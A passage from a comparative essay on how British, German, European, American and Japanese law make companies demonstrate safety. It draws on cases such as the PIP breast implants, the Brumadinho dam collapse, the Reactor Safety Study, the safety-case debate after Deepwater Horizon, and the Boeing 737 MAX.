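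The company's engineers therefore build the pipeline to the figures in the association's rules. An outside inspector, for example from one of the TÜV companies that grew out of the boiler associations, can then test the pipe against the same rules. This is a narrower task than assessing a British safety case, because the inspector only has to decide whether the pipe conforms. The people who wrote the rules have already decided that a conforming pipe is safe enough.

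Lawmakers could have tied the statute to the standard more directly. Copying the technical rule into the law or citing a dated edition tells the company exactly what to do, but lawmakers must then amend the law whenever engineers learn something new. They could also make whichever edition is current binding, but constitutional lawyers object that parliament would be handing its power to a private association. German lawmakers now clearly prefer the open clause, which has a long history. In 1794, the chapter on crimes and punishments in Prussia's general legal code already required builders to observe the recognised rules of their craft.

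### What the presumption does in court

If the pipeline leaks and the company followed the DVGW's rules, a court presumes that the company met its duty. The other side can rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that engineers had already abandoned the relevant rule as unsafe. The presumption has to be rebuttable because otherwise the DVGW would in effect be making law.

The company is free to use a different method, but it then has to prove that the profession generally recognises that method too. As an exception to this requirement, the constitutional principle of proportionality forbids the authorities to insist on a particular technical rule if the company achieves the same safety in another way.

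German law is less prescriptive than it looks, because a company may depart from the recognised standard if it can justify its own method. That burden of proof gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, and those that do have little need to write down why following it is safe. A prosecuted British employer has to justify its precautions whether or not it followed a standard. The difference is smaller in practice, since British regulators also tell operators to begin with good practice.

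### Who writes the standards

Because the standard carries so much weight, it matters who writes it. For workplace equipment and installations that need regular inspection, a public committee works out the rules. Its members come from federal and state authorities, accident insurers, inspection organisations, standards bodies, universities and industry. By law, the committee's rules take effect only after a ministry publishes them.

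In the gas example, the Energy Industry Act names a private association directly. This is clearer for companies but gives the association considerable freedom. The justification is that its procedures must be open to everyone with an interest in the subject, including non-members. Private standards bodies also publish their drafts so that outsiders can object, which the public committees almost never do.

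Critics complain that committees tend to write down what is technically possible rather than what is necessary, which raises costs. The DVGW replies in its journal that members from business, science and government balance each other, though this is partly an association's description of its own work. The definition of recognised rules lists consumers among those whose opinion counts, but manufacturers can usually spare more engineers for committee meetings than consumer groups can.

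### The New Approach in European law

Even voluntary national standards can keep foreign goods out, because customers and inspectors expect products to meet them. In 1985 the European Community adopted the "New Approach" to remove such barriers. Under it, product law sets only essential requirements, such as a general duty to protect users' health. The European standards bodies, including CEN and CENELEC, turn these requirements into dimensions, limits and tests.

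These bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU cites them in its Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, meaning it is assumed to meet the law unless someone shows otherwise. The manufacturer attaches the CE mark and can sell the product throughout the EU. For riskier products, an outside organisation must first take part in the conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the requirements. An organisation that an EU state has designated for this work is called a notified body.

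The European approach closely resembles German practice, but European lawmakers could not refer to "generally recognised technical rules", because no set of rules was recognised in every member state. They first had to have common standards written. The EU's AI Act uses the same arrangement for high-risk AI systems.

A presumption also covers only the requirements it is based on. In 2005, the CE mark on a water pipe showed that the pipe met European rules for construction products, but did not show how the pipe affected the quality of the drinking water inside. Several countries therefore kept their own tests, which differed so much that they again obstructed trade.

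### Technology without settled standards

The German approach works best for machines that many engineers have built and used for years. A new machine cannot satisfy the first technical clause through experience, because nobody has experience with it yet. There may also be no standard for it, in which case the presumption does not apply and an inspector has nothing to check the machine against.

The higher clauses are supposed to fill this gap, but they depend on leading experts, who may be few and may include the people building the machine. The Kalkar reactor was a prototype, and the Federal Constitutional Court admitted that only the future would show whether the decision to develop breeder technology had been useful or harmful. It held that the courts had no legal criteria for replacing the politicians' judgement with their own. The applicant and the licensing officials then have to construct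 a safety argument for the particular machine, much as a British operator does, which the open clause permits without providing a method.

### The PIP breast implants

Even a settled standard protects people only if somebody reliably checks the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and engaged TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of the implants in March 2004. The design specified a gel from the supplier Nusil, but criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using an unauthorised gel since October 2002.

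Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises thirteen times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach. The French health products agency discovered the fraud during a two-day inspection in March 2010. By then, PIP had sold almost a million of the defective implants worldwide, and an estimated 400,000 people were victims.

TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. It also points out that PIP systematically hid the evidence, and that French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland itself. In 2017, the European Court of Justice had partly supported this view of a notified body's role, holding that such bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or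 examine business records. But if there are signs that a device may not conform, they must take all the steps necessary.

The French litigation then depended on whether there had been such signs. TÜV Rheinland told the judges that there had been none, and that the reported rupture rate of PIP's implants, about 0.04 per cent between 2002 and 2007, had been average for the industry. Comparing gel purchases with production would have meant separating one gel from many other materials and products, which would have made sense only if the auditors already suspected something.

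France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), found signs of the fraud in records that the auditors acknowledged having checked. PIP's purchases of the authorised Nusil gel had fallen sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none but still made about 20,000 implants. PIP had removed the unauthorised gel from its purchasing database but had not falsified the figures for the Nusil gel. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

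The British distinction between evidence about a process and evidence about a product explains much of this failure. The auditors examined how PIP said it made implants, which was weak evidence of what the implants contained. The manufacturer also chose and paid its inspector, which gives any inspection company a reason to be lenient. The Cour de cassation did not need to decide whether this had influenced the auditors, because their lack of vigilance was enough for liability.

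The amount of compensation has been harder to settle. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence announced that it had admitted 13,456 claimants and confirmed a provisional payment of 3,000 euros for anxiety. It rejected another 6,205 because their documents did not prove they had the certified implant model. In a separate ruling, it ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 victims an average of 16,555 euros each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

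In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties, but it set aside the order to compensate everyone for implants made since April 2001. The appeal court had contradicted itself, since the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon.

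### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, another German inspection company, had declared the dam stable. Brazilian law governed the declaration, so the case is weak evidence about German statutes, but compared with PIP it more directly raises the question of who pays the inspector.

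The most serious allegations concern the reason for the declaration. ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported a criminal complaint against a TÜV SÜD employee, reports in its factsheet *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026) that several other firms had refused to certify the dam. Internal emails suggest that the subsidiary's staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused too. According to the Brazilian criminal investigation, they then lowered the standard of measurement so that the dam reached the required safety factor. If this is true, the inspectors changed the threshold to fit the dam, and the certificate gave almost no evidence of conformity.

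No court has yet established these allegations, and TÜV SÜD denies liability. Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by 'Significant Damages' Claim in Germany* (2021) reports that the company believes its subsidiary and Vale complied with the local laws and standards of the time. Its chief executive, Axel Stepken, told Hübner that "the operator is responsible for safety" (*TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*, 2019). Stepken also said that nobody knew what had happened at the dam after the September inspection, and the company's report had warned against using heavy equipment on it. The defence is reasonable to the extent that an inspector cannot control what an operator does later, but it does not answer the charge that the dam was already too weak when the inspectors certified it.

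More than 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for over 600 million euros. They argue that if its subsidiary had refused the declaration, the authorities would have evacuated the area and workers would have stayed out of the mine. A settlement attempt failed in 2021. The judges want to know what a German TÜV SÜD engineer knew about the dam and whether that was enough to judge its stability, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. On 2 December 2026 they heard the first of three engineers, a Brazilian who is also facing criminal proceedings at home. The Brazilian testified that colleagues had regarded the German as a kind of superior, according to Knauth (2026) in *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. The court scheduled further hearings for 3 and 10 December.

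A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February 2026, with hearings scheduled until May 2027. Prosecutors in Munich have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 but had brought no charge by 1 December 2026, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. The limitation period in Germany ends in January 2029.

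## American rules, risk calculations and liability

In the United States, what a company has to show about safety depends on what it makes. Refineries, airliners, cars and toasters come under different rules, and in each case an injured person may be able to sue. No single American rule corresponds to the British duty to reduce risk or the German presumption that recognised technique is safe. For nuclear reactors, American engineers added probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of parts and people to estimate how often accidents will happen.

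### Rules, certificates and recalls

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to obey the standards of a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It also gives them a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. If an inspector alleges a violation, the employer can contest it before an independent commission, where the government must prove its case. In general-duty cases, the government must also prove that a feasible precaution existed, whereas in Britain the employer must prove that none was reasonably practicable.

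OSHA's standard for plants that handle dangerous chemicals has 14 elements. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents for the federal government, said in a 2013 announcement, *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*, that companies can satisfy 12 of them just by carrying out specified activities. They do not have to reduce risk to any particular level or submit their safety programmes for review.

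Aircraft makers face stricter rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a design before airlines can fly it, and the maker has to show with tests and analyses that the design meets airworthiness standards. The FAA can let the maker's own employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

Under a 1966 American law, carmakers themselves certify that their new cars meet federal standards, without needing government approval. This is called self-certification. One standard requires a passenger car with cold brakes to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 70 metres. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them. If a car fails, or has a safety defect that no standard covers, the maker must recall the model and fix the fault free of charge. European authorities approve each type of car before sale, but American officials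 usually see a maker's evidence only if they ask for it, when people are already driving the cars.

Private bodies cover much of the rest. The engineer William Merrill founded what became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, with insurers' backing, to test electrical products, which were causing fires. The laboratory checks a product, such as a toaster, against a written standard and then inspects the factory. Retailers and insurers often insist on its mark, and OSHA lets employers use certain electrical equipment only if a laboratory it recognises has certified it. As with the boiler code, public authorities give legal force to rules that private engineers write.

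### Lawsuits after harm

In 1947, two years before the *Edwards* judgment in Britain, Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known American test of negligence, in a case about a barge that broke adrift in New York harbour. An owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L). Suppose a guard on a machine would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000, so a maker who leaves off a $5,000 guard is negligent. If the guard costs $15,000, the maker may leave it off, but a British employer would probably still have to fit it, because $15,000 is not grossly disproportionate to the risk.

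Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Since the 1960s, courts in most states have also held makers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Complying with a federal standard usually helps the defence but does not rule out liability, so a car maker that has met NHTSA's standards may still have to justify the design to a jury.

Liability encourages care, but it may discourage companies from writing down their reasoning. In 1981 a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford after a Pinto caught fire in a collision. Ford's managers had known that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had rejected cheap remedies to save money. A British safety case is supposed to record the precautions an operator has rejected and what they would have cost. An American company's lawyers have good reason to worry that such a document could be used against the company in court.

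| Product or place | What the company has to show | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Compliance with OSHA's standards and no recognised serious hazards | OSHA inspector, then a review commission | During operation |
| Airliner | Compliance of the design with airworthiness rules | FAA, or company employees acting for it | Before service |
| Car | Compliance with federal standards, on the maker's own certificate | NHTSA, through sample tests and defect investigations | Mostly after sale |
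| Electrical appliance | Conformity with a private standard | Testing laboratory | Usually before sale |
| Product that has injured someone | An answer to the claimant's evidence of a defect or negligence | Judge and jury | After harm |

### Adversarial legalism

The political scientist Robert Kagan uses the term "adversarial legalism" for the American habit of making policy, carrying it out and settling disputes through litigation dominated by lawyers. In a 2001 book of that title, he traced the habit to two conflicting wishes. Americans want the government to protect them from harm, but they distrust concentrated power and have divided it among many agencies, legislatures and courts. Lawsuits let citizens and companies hold these bodies to account.

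This helps to explain why American regulators prefer detailed rules. An inspector who rejects a company's safety argument as unconvincing may have to defend that opinion in court, where a missing guard rail is much easier to prove. The rules themselves must also survive legal challenge. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court set aside OSHA's attempt to cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one, because OSHA had not shown that exposure at the existing limit posed a significant risk. In 1972 a federal court had sent an airbag rule back to NHTSA, partly because the agency had not specified the test dummy objectively enough. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in 1990 that such cases pushed NHTSA away from writing standards and towards recalls, which it could defend more easily.

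Critics say Kagan exaggerates how much Americans sue. Most injured people never make a claim, and Cary Coglianese found in the 1990s that litigants challenged far fewer environmental rules than the four in five that officials often quoted. Others defend the lawsuits, because court cases forced asbestos and tobacco companies to disclose what they knew about their products. Daniel Kelemen, a scholar of European law, argued in 2011 that the European Union was developing its own version, which would make the habit less distinctively American. Kagan's theory also fits the early history of boilers poorly, since Massachusetts had detailed boiler rules by 1908, about half a century before the surge in litigation he describes. Fear of the courts therefore better explains why American regulators keep to detailed rules than why they first adopted them.

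### The Reactor Safety Study

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reactor designers at first relied on design basis accidents, conservative design and defence in depth. They assumed a severe accident, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and used pessimistic assumptions to show that the plant could withstand it. Since 1974, for instance, applicants have had to show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit if the coolant escaped. Defence in depth meant adding further barriers in case one failed. Designers did not yet calculate the probability of an accident, so the public could not learn from these methods how likely a disaster was.

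The Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power, wanted to show that a disaster was very unlikely. In 1972 it started a study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk because no American commercial reactor had yet had a serious release of radiation. They first drew event trees, which begin with a failure and branch according to whether each safety system then works or fails. To find the probability of each failure, they used fault trees, which trace a failure back to failures in smaller parts. In the study's example, the emergency equipment loses power if either of two electrical supplies fails. If each supply has a 0.001 probability of failing, the probability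 of losing power is about 0.002.

A simplified event tree can use that figure. Suppose, for illustration, that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a frequency of 0.001 a year) and that the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts even when it has power.

| Electric power | Emergency cooling | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | About 0.001 | Core survives |
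| Works | Fails | 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | Core melts |
| Fails | Cannot work | 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 | Core melts |

The probabilities of the two melting sequences add up to 0.000012 a year, or about one meltdown from this cause in 83,000 reactor-years. The full study traced thousands of sequences and put the total probability of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct only if the failures are independent. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000. But if the same maintenance error also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, a double failure is about eleven times as likely. The team searched hard for such common causes but admitted that nobody could prove it had considered every accident sequence.

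### From public reassurance to risk-informed licensing

The study's executive summary compared reactors with other dangers. With 100 reactors operating, it estimated the chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers. The summary listed the probabilities as accurate to within a factor of five either way, although the failure rates used to calculate them were generally uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100.

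After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. The group praised the method but thought that the error bounds were greatly understated. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to believe that Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk itself. An industry-side reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, estimated that the study had most likely put the average risk too high by a factor of 12. It also judged the error bounds too narrow by a factor of 13.

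In January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. The NRC still let its staff use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, for which the exact probabilities matter less.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Operator error and small coolant leaks contributed, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as significant. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, agency historian Thomas Wellock credits the accident with reviving risk assessment. Engineers no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies, so they could use the method to find weaknesses.

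The NRC now calls its approach risk-informed, meaning that it weighs calculated probabilities together with engineering judgement. It also has numerical safety goals. Its newest licensing rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), they are less prescriptive than the older rules and suit designs other than the usual water-cooled reactors, though applicants may still choose the older rules. The NRC says applicants can use risk analyses to gain flexibility in design and operation. This brings American reactor licensing closer to British practice, but it revives the problem of 1975, because engineers have the least data on failures in the newest designs.

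The change is also political. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the NRC issued Part 53 during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations that the president had ordered. The NRC expects the new rules to make licensing faster and cheaper.

### The dispute over safety cases

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that of the North Sea, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*.

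Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, advised the commission and helped write its report. But after studying safety cases in depth, she argued against importing them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She restated her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers.

The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is, and reviewers share the bias. The Nimrod safety case was a severe example, which Haddon-Cave called "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

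Leveson also doubted that regulators could judge whatever kind of argument a company chose to present. A European regulator had told her that his industry's systems were too complex to understand in detail, so he accepted probabilistic arguments instead. She asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. She also worried about staffing, since Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while two American agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She reported that some of the American companies that favoured safety cases saw them as a way around existing standards.

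Her last objection was the lack of comparative studies. Besides civil aviation, she pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which had an excellent record without safety cases. She also wrote in her 2011 paper that some industries that used safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

Peter Wilkinson replied to Leveson in *“The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation”: A review* (2011, revised 2014). He was advising the Chemical Safety Board on Deepwater Horizon and had earlier helped develop the British and Australian offshore regimes, so he was not a neutral judge. He pointed out that Leveson gave no source for the higher accident rates and said that North Sea data did not support them. He thought submarines were a poor comparison because one organisation runs a few similar classes of them, whereas oil platforms differ widely and belong to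 many companies. He accepted the danger of confirmation bias but said that British and Australian regulators countered it by rigorously challenging each case. He also cited a literature review, commissioned in Britain in 2003, that found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards.

Wilkinson was right about the accident rates. Reilly's figure even suggests that the North Sea was safer, although it cannot show that safety cases were the reason, since the two regions differ in many other ways. But Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias depends on a strong regulator, and one of Leveson's main objections was that the United States lacked one. They disagreed more about whether American agencies could run a safety case system than about safety cases in Britain.

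The dispute was also partly about what counts as a safety case. Peter Ladkin, whose message appears in Ricque's post to the same mailing list (2014), argued that the documents a manufacturer submits to the FAA already amount to one. The computer scientist John Rushby suggests in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the people who write a standard in effect build a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but rarely record the argument. On this view, aviation's good record supports having experts settle an argument once, through long experience, but is not evidence against safety arguments in general.

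### What the regulators decided

Offshore regulators made safety management programmes compulsory in 2010. Weaver (2014) writes in *The Role of the Regulator* that the new regime was meant to mimic many principles of the safety case. But operators can start work without the regulator first accepting a full safety case.

The debate moved onshore after 6 August 2012, when a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The resulting fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention. Chevron had failed for ten years to act on its employees' advice to install more resistant pipes, and no federal or state rule required it to do so. In December 2013 the staff of the Chemical Safety Board proposed that California adopt a safety case regime, which they said would have obliged Chevron to act.

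The Board, which can only make recommendations, met in Richmond the next month. Its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, cast the only vote for adopting the report, as KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) describes. The other two members gave the staff 120 days to answer questions about how well safety cases work. East Bay Express' *Feds Delay Safety Overhaul for Oil Refineries* stressed that this was a postponement, though many press reports described it as a rejection.

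The Board unanimously approved a final version in November 2014. CSB (2014) called for stronger process safety rules, a specified target for reducing risk and better-qualified inspectors, but its announcement no longer mentioned the safety case. California's refinery rules of 2017 require companies to reduce hazards to the greatest extent feasible. California thus adopted a British-style goal without requiring companies to have a safety case approved in order to operate.

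### Infusion pumps

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body. It received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with these pumps between 2005 and 2009, and many involved faulty software or confusing controls. The maker of a new pump normally has to show that the pump is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which gives little protection if the older pump has the same faults.

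In draft guidance in 2010 and a final version in 2014, the FDA therefore recommended that makers also submit an assurance case. A maker might claim that the pump will not deliver an overdose, then break that claim down by cause (such as a software error or a mistyped dose) and attach test results for each. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignores it risks a slower review. Confirmation bias remains a problem here too. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep out of a safety case.

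### The Boeing 737 MAX

Leveson had cited civil aviation as proof that prescriptive regulation works. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. Together the accidents killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The software met its specification, but the specification allowed it to act on one sensor although the aircraft had two such sensors.

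Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, so it rated the hazard well below catastrophic. For a hazard with that rating, the rules required less analysis and redundancy. Nobody had tested the assumption under realistic conditions. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

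The FAA was poorly placed to notice because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, whom Boeing chose, paid and managed. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. In the PIP case, by contrast, the manufacturer had hired an inspector from outside the company. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

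The FAA cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and accident rates fell during the decades when it delegated checks to manufacturers. Congress therefore kept delegation but tightened the terms. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, forbids companies to interfere with those employees, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

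The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by hiding how MCAS worked from the officials who set pilot training. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request.

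## Japanese ministry standards, consensus and public reassurance

Japanese ministries also regulate through detailed rules, but they usually agree on the content with industry beforehand and seldom have to defend it in court. They also issue administrative guidance, non-binding advice that firms usually follow. Officials and companies also try to give the public peace of mind, which British, German and American safety law does not require. In nuclear power, promising peace of mind made it harder to prepare for a severe accident.

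### From ministry ordinance to industry standard

Food slicers and mixers can easily injure a worker's hand. In 2013 Japan's labour ministry added compulsory rules for food-processing machines to its safety ordinance. *Discussion of the social system and regulations related to safety of machinery in Japan* (Umezaki, Fukuda and colleagues, 2015) reports that the industry has also been writing technical standards for these machines. Before changing such an ordinance, the ministry consults a council with equal numbers of workers, employers and independent experts. Employers can therefore raise objections before the rules change, which leaves them less reason to sue.

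Officials can also act without a new rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, they may advise a company but must not penalise it for refusing. Companies still have good reason to agree, because they will need permits from the same officials in future. In one well-known case, the Tokyo government held back a building permit while it urged a developer to settle with the neighbours. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officials may delay a permit in this way for a time, but not once the developer has clearly refused. Some guidance reaches companies through the labour ministry's regional offices. Its notice of 31 July 2007, for instance, explained the revised machinery guidelines to those offices.

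| Instrument | Author | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Binding, but some duties are only to make an effort | Employers must try to assess the risks of their machines |
| Ordinance | Ministry, after consulting its council | Binding | Food-processing machine rules of 2013 |
| Guidelines and notices | Ministry | Advice to companies | Machinery guidelines of 2001, revised in 2007 |
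| Japanese Industrial Standard (JIS) | Mostly industry committees | Voluntary unless a law refers to it | Standards for food-processing machines |

Guidance is quick to issue and revise, but Umezaki and colleagues fear that careful companies will follow the machinery guidelines while companies with many accidents ignore them, because nobody can enforce them. Small firms worry that adopting the European rules in full would only raise their costs.

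### Anzen and anshin

Japanese speakers often use the words *anzen* (safety) and *anshin* (reassurance or peace of mind) together. The Science Council of Japan's *Fostering a Sense of Reassurance in Engineering Systems* (2023) rejects the assumption, sometimes made by engineers, that a safe machine will automatically reassure people. Reassurance is a feeling that varies between people, spreads from one to another and can be excessive. The Council treats safety as a precondition for it, but people also need clear explanations, regular maintenance, fair compensation and reasons to trust the maker. They should also ask whether their own reassurance rests on evidence.

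Masao Mukaidono, a safety engineer who belonged to the Council's working group, has summed up the relationship as safety times trust equals *anshin*, so no amount of safety will reassure people who do not trust the maker at all. Before surveying railway passengers about the link between safety and *anshin*, Inutsuka and Saruwatari (2015) pointed out in *Correspondence between the Subject of Safety and the Subject of Anshin* that the link is not obvious even in such a familiar technology.

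The aim of reassurance changes what a safety argument has to show. An engineer who argues only for *anzen* (safety) can admit that some risk remains and explain why it is acceptable. That admission may worry an audience that wants *anshin* (peace of mind). The honest response is to explain the risk and earn people's trust, which Kikkawa, Shirato and colleagues call informed reassurance in *The Pursuit of Informed Reassurance*. It is easier to promise that there is no risk, or to add measures that calm people without making them much safer. For example, after finding mad cow disease in 2001, Japan tested all slaughtered cattle. The government stopped requiring tests on the youngest animals in 2005 because the tests could hardly ever detect the disease in them, but prefectures kept testing these animals until 2013, largely to reassure consumers.

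### Attentive workers and safe machines

Suppose a worker reaches into a jammed packaging machine to clear it. In traditional Japanese safety management, the company trains workers to switch the machine off first, and it treats an injury as a sign that someone was careless. A machine safety engineer would instead fit a guard that cuts the power when the worker opens it, so that the worker is protected even after forgetting the rule.

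Mukaidono (2011) argued for the second approach in a foreword for a construction machinery journal, four months after the Fukushima accident. He wrote that machines eventually break and people eventually make mistakes, however careful they are, so engineers should make the machine safe before they rely on human attention.

There is some evidence that this would save lives. Umezaki and colleagues draw on an earlier analysis of 129 deaths in the Tokyo region, nearly all of them workers trapped or crushed by machines. Protective equipment was missing or inadequate in 102 cases (79 per cent), and guards alone might have prevented about two-thirds of the deaths. But these are estimates of what equipment could have done, and the data were about ten years old in 2015.

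The worker-based approach also has defenders. Lecture material from the Tokyo University of Science (2010) contrasts diligent Japanese workers, who keep improving their workplaces, with Western engineers, who design safety systems from risk analysis and rely on contracts and manuals. It puts the Japanese accident rate at a tenth of the Western rate but gives no supporting figures. A German safety specialist interviewed by Umezaki and colleagues thought that average safety was about the same in both countries, but that the gap between good and bad companies was wider in Japan.

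The lecturer agreed that Japan could no longer depend on its workers. Companies had cut staff, outsourced work and ended lifetime employment, so experience no longer passed reliably from one generation to the next. Automation had also left very few people in some enormous factories, where a small fire could grow before anyone dealt with it.

Scholars disagree about why Japan came to rely on workers. Umezaki and colleagues mention several cultural theories, including one that contrasts Western hunters with Japanese farmers. They also cite a more practical explanation from Nakamura, a safety engineer. Western companies developed most technologies themselves and had to engineer solutions to the early failures, whereas Japanese companies imported machines after others had solved these problems, so following the rules was usually enough. Historians could test this explanation industry by industry,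 which would be much harder with the hunter-farmer theory.

The two approaches can also support each other. In one Japanese car plant, engineers imagined a production line without its guards, to force themselves to remove the hazards the guards covered. They eliminated a lift and reduced the force of the conveyors, and reported fewer stoppages and fewer chances of injury.

### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

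International standards bodies have defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", accepting that some risk always remains. Many Japanese safety campaigns instead start from the ideal that work accidents must never happen. A safety text from Kumamoto University claims that people in Japan think safety means zero risk, while people elsewhere know this to be impossible. This claim is too sweeping, but it describes the attitude that Japan's machinery guidelines had to overcome.

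The labour ministry, MHLW, issued the guidelines in 2001. It modelled them on the draft of ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machines, but addressed them to employers as well as designers. The designer lists the hazards, estimates each risk and reduces it in a fixed order, which JMTBA, the machine tool builders' association, explains in its training material. Designers must first try to remove each hazard, then guard only the hazards they cannot remove, and finally warn users about the remaining risk.

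The designer also has to know when to stop reducing risk. The Japanese version of the international definition defines tolerable risk as risk that society accepts in the circumstances, given its current values. ISO 12100 instead uses "adequate risk reduction" because, according to an MHLW glossary, the standard's drafters feared that "tolerable risk" would oblige some countries to state a fixed limit. Reduction is adequate if it at least meets the legal requirements, taking current technology into account. The designer's argument therefore resembles one under a German technical clause, because it compares the machine with current engineering rather than with a numerical limit.

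A method is easier to copy than the thinking behind it. British labour inspectors told Umezaki and colleagues that Japanese risk assessments were more meticulous than British ones, but that British workplaces better understood what risk meant.

Conventional machine safety separates people from moving machines or stops the machine when someone comes near. Neither works well when a person and a robot have to share a task. Kabe, of a Japanese safety engineering institute, therefore proposes adding a principle of coexistence. Mukaidono has developed a similar idea, "collaborative safety", in which people, machines and their surroundings exchange information. For example, a worker on a building site might wear a tag that reports their location, so that an excavator slows as they approach and stops only if it might hit them.

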